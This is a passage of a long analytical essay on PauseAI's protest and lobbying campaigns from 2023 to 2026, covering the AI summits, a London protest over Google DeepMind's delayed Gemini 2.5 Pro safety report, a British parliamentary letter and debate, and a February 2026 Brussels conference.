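At the start of December, the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to the US Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) mainly argues that Washington risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect.

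All this was about China, and a politician could consistently oppose the MATCH Act and favour a treaty on superintelligence. But a parliament that tries this hard to protect ASML's sales to China is unlikely to volunteer to restrict the company's much larger business elsewhere.

### Why London drew bigger crowds

Eleven weeks after the Amsterdam protest, more than 300 people marched in London, by PauseAI's first count (2026). *Organisers say 200,000 join Amsterdam rally against Gaza war* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that a march in Amsterdam about the war in Gaza drew 200,000 people in November 2026, according to its organisers, so a Dutch dislike of demonstrating does not explain the difference in turnout between the two AI protests.

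*Hundreds of Protestors Bust Into Construction Site to Stop Microsoft Data Center* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that hundreds of people protested against AI that same month at Microsoft's unfinished data centre in Amsterdam. *Protesters Break Into Microsoft Data Center Site To Campaign Against AI* (Walker, 2026) reports that about 100 of them climbed into the site and hung up banners. PauseAI's rules forbid that kind of action. Its undated sign-up page for an Amsterdam protest promises a permit and no blocked traffic.

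A more likely explanation is that PauseAI has few allies in the Netherlands. In London it marched with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's present harms, and with other grassroots organisations. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art". Meindertsma had tried something similar in the Netherlands in June 2023, by helping to start a petition asking politicians to take control of AI. The first draft said more about existential risk, but the final text concentrated on prejudice, disinformation and privacy because, Meindertsma told Van Heezik, fewer people would have signed the earlier version. Several well-known writers signed the petition, but the digital-rights organisation Bits of Freedom and the research institute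 Waag refused because it still mentioned extinction, if only briefly.

Bits of Freedom has not softened since. In its *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), policy adviser Nadia Benaissa writes of "AI-hysterie" and points to harms that many people already live with. In November 2026 the ZZD-coalitie, a civil-society coalition that wants more democratic control of digital technology, criticised the government's AI plans, but over large data centres and the lack of public consultation. These groups might well oppose the same companies as PauseAI. British campaigners who disagreed about extinction risk still marched together, so the disagreement does not rule out a Dutch coalition, but nobody seems to have built one.

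London also has easier targets for protest. Marchers there could walk from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. In Amsterdam, PauseAI had to explain why people worried about chatbots should protest against ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories and is the most valuable company on the Dutch stock market.

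## Protests at the AI summits: Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

PauseAI organised international protests around the first three AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. It announced protests in more countries each time, but there is little sign that the crowds grew. London seems to be the only European city with published head counts, and about 20 people protested there in both 2024 and 2025.

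| Date | European locations announced | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | London, The Hague, Copenhagen | None |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | None |
| 13 May 2024 | London, Berlin and at least one place in Norway | About 20 in London, by a reporter |
| 7–11 February 2025 | Paris, London, Brussels, Berlin, Stockholm, Copenhagen, Oslo, Kristiansand, Trondheim, Prague, Zürich, Milan | About 20 in London, by a local newspaper |

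Some of the smaller protests may never have taken place.

### The international protest of October 2023

PauseAI had asked for a summit since its first weeks. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* says this was the group's primary goal at the time and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". The gap was only about two weeks, since PauseAI counts the Microsoft protest in Brussels as its first and Rishi Sunak's government announced the summit on 7 June 2023. But a few protests of fewer than ten people are unlikely to have persuaded a prime minister who was also hearing from famous scientists and the heads of AI companies.

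Britain's decision gave the protesters a government to appeal to. PauseAI (2023) called volunteers to the government's Office for AI in Westminster on 29 June to urge Sunak to take the lead on a pause. In July the protesters went to the Foreign Office with their appeal to the UN Security Council, because Britain's ambassador presided over the Council that month.

The larger protest came on Saturday 21 October, eleven days before the summit. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) first advertised it as planned for seven countries, including Belgium (in Brussels), Germany, Italy and Israel. By the eve of the protest, those four had dropped out and Australia, Canada and Denmark had joined. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, announced seven locations in six countries. It said that money and clever arguments could not replace turning up in person.

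The organisers called on each country's delegates to put safety first at the summit and to argue for a pause. Protesting in Ottawa or Melbourne made sense even though the summit was in England, because Canada and Australia were sending delegations.

In London, PauseAI met in Parliament Square at 2 p.m. Foot's article the day before had previewed the event as the group's "biggest protest yet". Alistair Stewart, one of the British organisers, told Foot he was worried about job losses, disinformation, the possible use of AI in court sentencing and mass surveillance by governments, and, last, extinction. He thought the British government was taking the subject more seriously than other governments, but that protesters had to keep telling it that it was not doing enough. The article also quoted Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, who praised Britain's new AI Standards Hub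 and did not mention a pause.

Nobody seems to have published a count for the Parliament Square protest, but Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK, has said that even the group's largest protest up to about spring 2025 drew fewer than 50 people. Campaign for AI Safety, which was also paying for a few billboards in London, reported afterwards that "voices around the world" had united, without saying how many. It noted that ControlAI, a professional campaign organisation, was advertising more heavily in the city. ControlAI had commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, which, if roughly right, means that millions of people agreed with the protesters but did not attend.

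### Outside the fence at Bletchley Park

PauseAI went to Bletchley Park on Wednesday 1 November, the first day of the summit. PauseAI (2023) credited Britain with calling the meeting, putting £100 million into AI safety and announcing an AI Safety Institute, but demanded "an immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI. It repeated its October demands to policymakers and delegates. It also argued that AI company leaders who were willing to sign statements that AI could kill everyone should say openly that they would prefer not to build it. This was the easiest demand to meet, because a company could support a pause in principle without losing ground to its rivals.

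The summit's organisers had already rejected the protesters' main demand. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had said that a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". PauseAI replied that the government was relying on forecasts made before ChatGPT. Meindertsma said that in 2020 forecasters had expected human-level AI in 2055, and that the average prediction was now 2026. Whether AI has reached that level by the end of 2026 depends on the definition, but 2055 now looks much too late. The protesters had the stronger argument about timelines, though a short timeline does not by itself prove that a pause would work.

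The protesters at Bletchley Park did not get near the delegates. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, describes high metal fences, road blocks, pouring rain, and police on foot, bicycles and horses. The placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, had an eight-year-old sister and doubted that she would live to be an adult. Kumar expected an AI cleverer than people to use up the resources they need, or to make the planet uninhabitable for its own reasons, perhaps by causing a nuclear winter to cool its servers. John Angus, a Bletchley resident, was already worried about work and told Rowley that the town had nothing new but nail bars and takeaways.

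Neither Rowley nor PauseAI gives a head count for the protest, though PauseAI lists New Scientist as having covered it. As he left the venue, Sunak warned that it was "important not to be alarmist". He does not seem to have been responding to the protesters, but the remark was a fair summary of his government's attitude to their demand.

About 100 guests had met inside. The Bletchley Declaration that governments signed there mentioned the problem of controlling AI, and further summits were to follow in South Korea and France. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* concludes that "for all the carping" the meeting had moved the world forward on AI safety. Meindertsma partly agreed, calling the declaration a small first step, but said the world needed binding treaties like the Montreal Protocol or the ban on blinding laser weapons.

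The ozone comparison has merit because a vague declaration can lead to a binding treaty. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that recognised the damage to the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical, and the binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But manufacturers of refrigerators could switch to other chemicals, whereas companies that sell frontier AI have no obvious substitute for it, and two years after Bletchley governments had not begun to negotiate a treaty. The laser ban of 1995 is closer to a pause in another way, because states gave up the weapon before it came into general use, though they lost little by doing so because no large industry depended on it.

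### Seoul and the few ministers who mattered

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. PauseAI protested in thirteen countries on 13 May. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) quotes PauseAI's website, which said the aim was to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" who would attend to be "the adults in the room". PauseAI wanted them to make an international AI safety agency the summit's main goal. DailyAI points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a similar agency.

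This was a sensible plan for a small group, because a government's position at a summit may depend on one or two ministers and their advisers, whereas winning over a parliament takes a majority. But ministers at international meetings usually defend a policy that their whole government has agreed, and a small crowd outside gives them little reason to change it. The British ministers were also distracted by domestic politics. Sunak called a general election on 22 May, the second day of the summit, and his party lost it six weeks later.

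In an early version of its announcement, PauseAI (2024) wrote that AI's destruction of humanity seemed not only possible "but also likely", because average estimates of the probability ranged from 9% to 40%. Even 40% is less than an even chance, so the group overstated its own figures by writing "likely", though a 9% chance would be alarming enough.

The best record of the day in Europe is *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024), by a journalist who was there. Gordon counted "20 or so" people in London outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy. They chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". The count is independent of PauseAI, which would have had no reason to invent such a low number.

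Several protesters gave Gordon more than one reason for coming. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate who gave a speech, said nobody could trust companies that treated their workers badly and took other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had seen demand for her work fall sharply since ChatGPT came out, but said she came mainly because she feared what future models might do. Anthony Bailey, who later led PauseAI's software team, thought the systems people could most easily lose control of would also be the most profitable, so companies would build them unless somebody persuaded them not to. Bailey's argument is the most specific to PauseAI, because the complaints about jobs and stolen work would justify better labour and copyright law but would not by themselves require an international pause.

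The main critic Gordon cites is Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had said that people were exploiting fear of AI and might scare the public away from its benefits. LeCun was not talking about this protest, and Gordon's article mentions no ministers.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster version of its main model, on the same day. This made it harder for the protests to get attention in the technology press, but it also gave journalists an obvious contrast. DailyAI and the San Francisco broadcaster KQED each mentioned both events in one article. DailyAI doubted that placards and leaflets would be enough. It noted that campaigns on nuclear weapons and climate change had succeeded partly because world leaders accepted the dangers, while AI's future risks had to compete with benefits people could already see.

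PauseAI did not get the agency it wanted. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that attendance was lower than at Bletchley and that the organisers had added topics other than safety, which made the meeting less distinctive. CSIS still counts the growing number of national AI safety institutes as a substantive result, because they give governments people who can study and test the models. *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI* (Kim and Chan, 2024) reports that AI companies also pledged to shut down systems if they could not control the most extreme risks. This would be a kind of pause, but each company would decide for itself when to begin one.

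### PauseAI France and the Paris summit

France hosted the next summit. PauseAI had only recently found someone to build a national group there. Maxime Fournes, a machine-learning engineer, had become worried after OpenAI's 2022 advances and taken a sabbatical to consider what to do. He joined PauseAI in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and then worked full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly on the French chapter, Pause IA. When PauseAI made him chief executive in December 2025, it wrote that French publications had run about 30 articles on the chapter's protests and that many podcasts featuring him had passed 100,000 views.

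Fournes and his colleagues planned both a protest and a conference for the weekend before the Paris summit. Pause IA's *Presentation Document*, written to attract partners before the group had settled on a venue, describes a "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI" on 8 or 9 February 2025. The group planned panels on AI governance, scientific posters, a competition for young researchers and a presentation of its proposed treaty. It hoped for more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations. PauseAI has since credited the French chapter with the largest French-speaking conference on AI safety up to mid-2026. It did not name the event, but may plausibly have meant this forum.

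PauseAI's *Next International Protest* called for demonstrations in 18 cities between 7 and 11 February, although Zürich and Milan still lacked details. The group complained that the summit's organisers had built the agenda around public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, leaving very little time for safety. It asked governments to work on treaties to restrain the companies racing to build more dangerous systems, to plan the international bodies that would enforce those treaties, and to share good practice. The word "pause" appears only in the description of the organisation, not in these requests. PauseAI may have wanted to ask for something that delegates could imagine agreeing to, since almost any government could accept the request to share good practice.

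Nobody seems to have published a count for the protests in Paris, Brussels or Stockholm. PauseAI says this round of protests was larger than the one in May 2024 and added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It may well have covered more places, but that is little evidence of how many people took part. The invitation to *2 PauseAI Copenhagen protest* (2025) suggests that some organisers expected small groups. The host offered to bring a printed sign for everyone who registered, and probably hot drinks, and PauseAI Denmark would pay for dinner at a nearby restaurant.

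### Twenty people in Parliament Square

The London protest was on Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened. Westminster Extra counted around 20 people in Parliament Square, about as many as Gordon had seen nine months earlier. The protesters wanted the leaders in Paris to agree an "AI Pause Treaty", a blunter demand than the one in the international announcement. Miller, who co-hosted the protest, said that governments were racing ahead "with no consent from society". He wanted Britain to show international leadership, since its AI Safety Institute was the biggest in the world, but the prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to Paris.

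The turnout does not fit Miller's very rough estimate that attendance at his movement's protests doubles every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 20 people in May 2024 to nearly 50 in February 2025. Miller calls the protest an anomaly. He says that he was busy at the time and put far less work into organising it than into other protests, and that attendance always depends heavily on that work.

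This is believable, particularly as later London protests were much bigger. But it means turnout is a poor measure of public concern about AI. If a crowd can shrink by more than half because one organiser is busy, a larger crowd may show only that somebody had more time or money to organise it.

### What happened inside the Grand Palais

Leaders met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The event's name had changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", and according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adopting AI. Emmanuel Macron announced a large investment plan in a television interview on the Sunday evening. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, in the French technology newsletter Cafetech, described the event as a vast operation to promote France. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called it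 "a successful fundraiser" but described the outlook for safety as poor.

The final text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), refers to participants from more than 100 countries, far more than at Bletchley. But the United States and Britain refused to sign it, according to a Guardian article collected in Coste's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told the audience that America would dominate AI. PauseAI had hoped for a treaty that bound the leading AI powers, but the United States, the most important of them, would not sign even a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

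No French official seems to have answered PauseAI directly, but Macron's general view was clear enough. Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025) quotes him telling regional newspapers that "we should not be afraid of innovation". It also mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had challenged American leadership in January by releasing a powerful model for free. DeepSeek's success probably made restraint harder to argue for in Paris, because it gave France reason to think it could catch up and America reason to think others would.

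Other groups also protested around the Paris summit. Students from the anti-industrial assembly AGAIP blocked a university building at the Campus Condorcet on 7 February, and the assembly invited people to a rally outside the Grand Palais two days later (AGAIP, 2025). At a "counter-summit", trade unionists denounced chatbots at work and in schools (VOA, *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects*, 2025). The French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net attacked President Macron's wish to "accelerate" the spread of AI in public services and described a new coalition against it, Hiatus (*AI Action Summit*).

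Like PauseAI, these critics objected to the summit, but their concern was what AI was already doing to workers and citizens. Journalists looking for opposition in Paris could therefore choose from several groups, some much larger and older than PauseAI, which had been easier to notice at Bletchley.

### Why PauseAI followed the summits

AI summits make it easier for a volunteer movement to coordinate protests and get press coverage. The host announces the date months ahead, so people in a dozen countries can prepare for the same day. Journalists are already writing about AI that week and can use a photograph of a protester with a placard, so the movement doesn't need an event of its own to attract them. Without the Seoul summit, a protest by 20 people outside a ministry would hardly have made international news. Gordon's article in TIME opens with the coming summit, and DailyAI also used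 it to explain why the protests mattered.

Summits also suit PauseAI's demands. A national minister can reply that no country can reasonably pause alone, and PauseAI largely agrees. That answer no longer works at a summit, where the other countries are present. PauseAI's page on the Seoul summit states, "The only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit."

PauseAI cites two treaties as examples: the Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals. Diplomats agreed both at conferences called to conclude a treaty, after rounds of negotiation under the UN Environment Programme. The AI summits had no mandate to conclude a treaty. Leaders came for two days to make speeches and approve a statement that officials had mostly drafted beforehand, so a protest on the opening day came late to influence it. Protesters in London in 2025 could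 already see this, because a draft of the Paris statement had leaked the week before and contained very little on safety.

PauseAI proposed making summits more productive by having delegates learn about AI safety before they came and spend the first few days on lessons about neural networks, the AI market and the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. Negotiations would follow. The proposal rests on the belief that ministers who understood the danger would want to stop AI development.

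The Paris summit was evidence against the belief that governments will act once they understand the risk. By then governments had attended two summits with safety on the agenda, and Britain had built an institute staffed with experts, yet the leaders in Paris talked mainly about investment and competition. Some may still have misunderstood the risk, but others probably understood the argument and gave more weight to growth or to what their rivals would do. PauseAI's current leaders have moved towards this second explanation, and now say that sympathetic politicians fail to act because voters do not press them to.

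The protests did not keep safety at the centre of the summits. An American election and the race with China contributed far more to this change than any failing of the protesters, and nobody can say what the agenda would have been without the protests. But by organising around the summits, the protesters depended on the hosts, who could change the subject. For the New Delhi summit in February 2026, PauseAI relied less on protests outside the venue. Twelve of its national groups ran a joint campaign and sent thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries.

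The French group has also begun to look for more promising meetings. In November 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) announced a march on the 14th from the American embassy to the Chinese one, and called the route highly symbolic. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* explains the date. Donald Trump was due in China four days later for the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, where he was to meet Xi Jinping. Pause IA and its partner, Stop The AI Race, wanted the two presidents to agree to end the AI race. Neither would be in Paris for the march, but together they had more power to grant a pause than all the signatories of the Grand Palais declaration. The march was to finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948.

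## London, 2025: the protest at Google DeepMind and the letter from politicians

By early 2025 PauseAI had spent almost two years asking governments for a pause, without success. Its British chapter, led by Joseph Miller, now made a narrower complaint, that Google had broken a written promise. At the Seoul summit the company had agreed to be open about how it assesses the risks of its most powerful AI models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model released by then, but published no safety report for three weeks.

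### What Google promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The companies promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it (paragraph I) and to define in advance which risks would be intolerable (II). If they cannot keep a model's risks below that level, they promise not to develop or deploy it (IV). They promise to be publicly transparent about these steps, except where that would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information (VII). They also promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks (VIII).

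The wording of the Seoul text leaves companies a lot of room. They need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The text sets no deadline for publishing a safety report and does not define deployment. It gives a role to a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. Nothing in the text clearly obliged Google to let Britain's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) test a model before release.

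According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed at Bletchley Park to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico found in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so.

### The case against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". Within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests but had not published a report because the release was experimental. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the AI Security Institute had tested the model, as it had earlier versions of Gemini, Google did not answer.

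Google then published a model card, which describes a model and its tests, on 16 April. It was eight pages long, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of detail, reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It now mentioned external testers but did not name them.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concludes that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I and explicitly violated paragraph VIII. This distinction is fair. Google said it had tested the model before release, so under paragraph I PauseAI could complain only that the report was late and at first left out external testing. Google's position is weaker under paragraph VIII. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no government, provided it says so, and Google would not say even when a journalist asked. Google could point out that paragraph VIII,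 like paragraph I, sets no deadline, but a promise to explain is of little use if the company can wait until the public has been using the model for months.

Google gave the Islington Tribune the same statement before and after PauseAI's protest that summer, saying it was committed to developing AI safely and continued to "evolve" its testing and reporting. It did not give a detailed answer until late August, when a spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

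TIME noted that Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Miller told TIME that PauseAI was worried about these cases too but had focused on Google because it was close by.

### A mock trial in King's Cross

PauseAI held its protest on Monday 30 June, straight after PauseCon, its first training conference for volunteers. The conference ran over the weekend in Shoreditch, east London. Miller says it brought together around 60 volunteers from various countries to learn about organising and public speaking. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) offered lodging for up to 50 of them and announced that, with so many activists in one place, the group would hold its "biggest ever protest". Miller says the weekend gave the German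 chapter new energy, and that the chapter later collected 150 professors' signatures for a petition.

The protesters staged a mock trial of Google outside DeepMind's offices in Handyside Street. PauseAI had told the Islington Tribune to expect more than 100 people, and 100 had signed up online. Shu (2025), in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)*, put the turnout at about 60. Miller says no earlier PauseAI protest had reached 50 people, so if Shu is right, this was the group's largest up to then.

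Many of the protesters may have been PauseCon volunteers who had stayed on for the Monday. Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress about AI, had flown in from Philadelphia. The turnout is therefore better evidence of how many committed activists PauseAI could gather in one place than of how worried Londoners were.

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) demands that Google treat any model the public can use as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and outside groups have tested each model and when. PauseAI presented this as asking Google only to keep its promises, but the Seoul text requires neither a timetable nor the dates of tests. On the sign-up page, PauseAI also asked for "proper external testing" before release, which Google had promised only to consider where appropriate.

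The protesters talked about much more than model cards. In Loubser's report for the Islington Tribune, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Bergman predicts that AI will kill "every single person you've ever met" unless governments regulate it, and complains that AI companies face less regulation than a meat packer or a hairdresser. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, worried about jobs and said that German law graduates were struggling to find work because firms were giving beginners' tasks to AI.

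The modest demand made PauseAI's ultimate goal easier to miss. The group's page on the protest still gave that goal as a moratorium on frontier AI, but Shu, who follows AI protests closely enough to publish a round-up of them, believed that the group was "not specifically in favor of an AI moratorium". People walking past DeepMind's offices could easily have made the same mistake.

### Sixty-three signatures

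PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their representatives and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter repeats the three demands from the protest and accuses the company of a "troubling breach of trust". PauseAI published it on 29 August. TIME reported it first, and Fortune followed the same day with *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The two magazines gave the complaint a far larger audience than the Islington Tribune could.

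Both magazines reported 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, from more than ten parties. They include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a film director and peer who campaigns on digital rights. Only 14 of the 63 were MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, two of them as bishops, and 27 sat in the devolved parliaments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, which have little say over AI companies. Eight of the 14 MPs were from the Greens and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, and they were all the MPs those two parties had at the time. Three were from Labour, the governing party.

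The list of signatories was still remarkable for a group that could get about 60 people to a protest. The modest demand probably helped. The letter never mentions a pause, so politicians could sign it without supporting one, though it cites Hinton's and Bengio's estimates that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, made an argument that doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. He compared Google to a carmaker that puts a vehicle on the road and asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

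Miller wanted a better model card, but he also told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration. Google's behaviour was useful evidence for Miller's argument, since the company took five months to answer a simple question about a public promise.

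The letter seems to have helped produce that answer. Google had avoided the question in April, then gave the information in August to a journalist who was writing about the letter. TIME's reporting also helped, but TIME would not have published that article without the letter.

### From written questions to Westminster Hall

The complaint had reached Parliament before the protest. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists a written question of 24 June asking whether ministers would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google. The page also lists a question of 2 July asking whether the government thought Google had complied. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave the same reply to both. She said that the government expected companies to stand by their agreements, that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with them, and that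 Google had recently published a framework, which she welcomed. She did not say whether Google had complied.

In October PauseAI showed a documentary in Parliament about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* explains that Britain's AI bill might not take effect before 2027, and that MPs could learn from California what lobbying to expect. The newsletter says that "PauseAI volunteers and MPs" attended. When pressed, Miller later said that two MPs, one peer and four or five members of staff had been there.

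The AI safety debate on 10 December did better. It took place in Westminster Hall, a side chamber where MPs discuss a subject and a minister replies, but nobody votes. Miller says PauseAI proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. He believes three MPs used its notes: Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, both independents, and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru.

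The transcript in Parallel Parliament (2025) supports his account most clearly in the case of Mohamed, who opened the debate. Mohamed thanked Miller and his colleague Jonathan Bostock by name and urged MPs to read PauseAI's briefing. He went through the warnings of Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and said that a sandwich was more regulated than AI companies. Shu lists the June protest under a slogan nearly identical to the sandwich comparison, though other campaigners use it too. Adam described what happened to the Californian bill and blamed lobbyists for its defeat, which was also the message of PauseAI's screening.

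The three men asked for quite different things. Mohamed wanted an AI bill and perhaps a parliamentary committee on AI. Adam wanted a bill and a stronger AI Security Institute, but said the question was "not whether to halt its progression", which is nearly the opposite of PauseAI's position. Only Lake came close to the group's main demand. He called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence until people can understand and control it, and asked the government to bring the United States and China together at a summit on safety.

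Many other speakers had different worries, such as fake nude images, chatbots that give suicide advice, novelists' incomes and AI translation into sign language. The Labour MP Sarah Russell noticed people from another group, ControlAI, in the public gallery. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, thought it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and declined to say when a bill might come. He answered Lake by listing the international bodies in which Britain was already discussing AI, and did not mention a prohibition.

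PauseAI gained an ally through the debate. Miller says Mohamed has since tabled one of the group's amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and asked for its help with questions to ministers. Lake did not table the amendment but still replies to the group.

### Did the letter change what Google did?

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, less than twelve weeks after the letter, and gave the AI Security Institute access to it beforehand. Miller mentions this access when he lists the letter among his chapter's achievements, but he does not quite say that the letter caused it.

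Google had moved toward what the letter asked for. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview", a label much like "experimental", but this time it had a safety report ready, and The Stack quoted it in its article on the launch. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that outside groups had tested a similar, earlier version of the model using their own methods. It did not fully meet the demand for names and dates. On chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for example, it refers only to "third party evaluator(s)".

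There are other good explanations. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. If so, the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse, after which Google returned to its usual practice. Their post also announces a broader research agreement, which the two sides were probably negotiating that autumn, and early access to a new model would have been a natural part of good relations. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models also began to apply in August 2025, between the two releases. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro uses the Act's term "systemic risk", so the company may have been thinking more about EU regulation than about the 63 British politicians.

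Showing that the letter made the difference would first require knowing when Google agreed to the early access. If Google agreed before 29 August, the letter cannot be the cause, though the June protest still might be. Emails or testimony from people at Google or the institute could show whether the letter came up when they made the decision. It would also help to know why the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro late. If the launch was rushed, Google may have needed no outside pressure to do better next time.

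It would also be useful to compare Google with companies that PauseAI had not targeted. If they all gave the institute early access that autumn, the cause was probably industry-wide, whereas a change at Google alone would suggest that the letter mattered more. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a written question requesting almost exactly this information about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied on 14 January that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

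## Brussels, February 2026: a conference inside the European Parliament and a protest outside

On Monday 23 February 2026, PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament and then a demonstration in the square outside. PauseAI's leaders say that eight MEPs attended the conference, and the group estimates that about 100 people joined the demonstration. In May 2023, about five people stood outside Microsoft's office, a few minutes' walk away.

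Nearly everything known about the day comes from PauseAI. The group published photographs and says journalists attended, but no recording, independent news report or statement from any of the MEPs has turned up. The quotations below are therefore PauseAI's selection from a discussion that probably lasted hours.

### How PauseCon came to Brussels

The conference and the demonstration closed PauseCon Brussels, the group's second training conference for volunteers. Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* credits the event to Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who wanted another PauseCon after attending the first, in London, and paid for it. Miller's British chapter organised it on behalf of PauseAI Global.

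PauseAI first planned the event for December 2025. The registration page, *PauseCon Brussels 2025*, offered accommodation and training in community building, social media and digital organising, and promised flyering in the city and the group's "biggest ever protest". In November the organisers moved the event to 21–23 February. PauseAI said the old dates were too close to Christmas for several speakers and participants, and that with the new ones it had secured Stuart Russell for a talk and a panel discussion with European lawmakers. Russell co-wrote the textbook most AI students learn from, so he gave MEPs a reason to attend that the group could hardly have provided by itself.

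About 80 people from fifteen countries took part, roughly 20 more than in London. They spent the weekend making placards and attending workshops on campaign strategy, communications and organising. On Monday morning they went to the Parliament, where the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář hosted the conference. Any MEP can book a room for an outside group, so the venue did not imply the Parliament's endorsement. Eight of the 720 MEPs attended, though PauseAI says the panellists came from four political families.

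The demonstration ran from 15:30 to 16:30 on the Place du Luxembourg. The organisers had planned a large black box as the centrepiece, representing AI systems that nobody can see into or control. If the count of 100 is right, this was PauseAI's largest protest until the London march five days later, on 28 February. But the 80 people from PauseCon were already in Brussels, with placards, so few of the demonstrators may have been local. PauseAI had also relied largely on conference attendees for its 2025 protest at Google DeepMind.

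### What PauseAI asked of the EU

In its announcement, PauseAI called on the EU to do three things:

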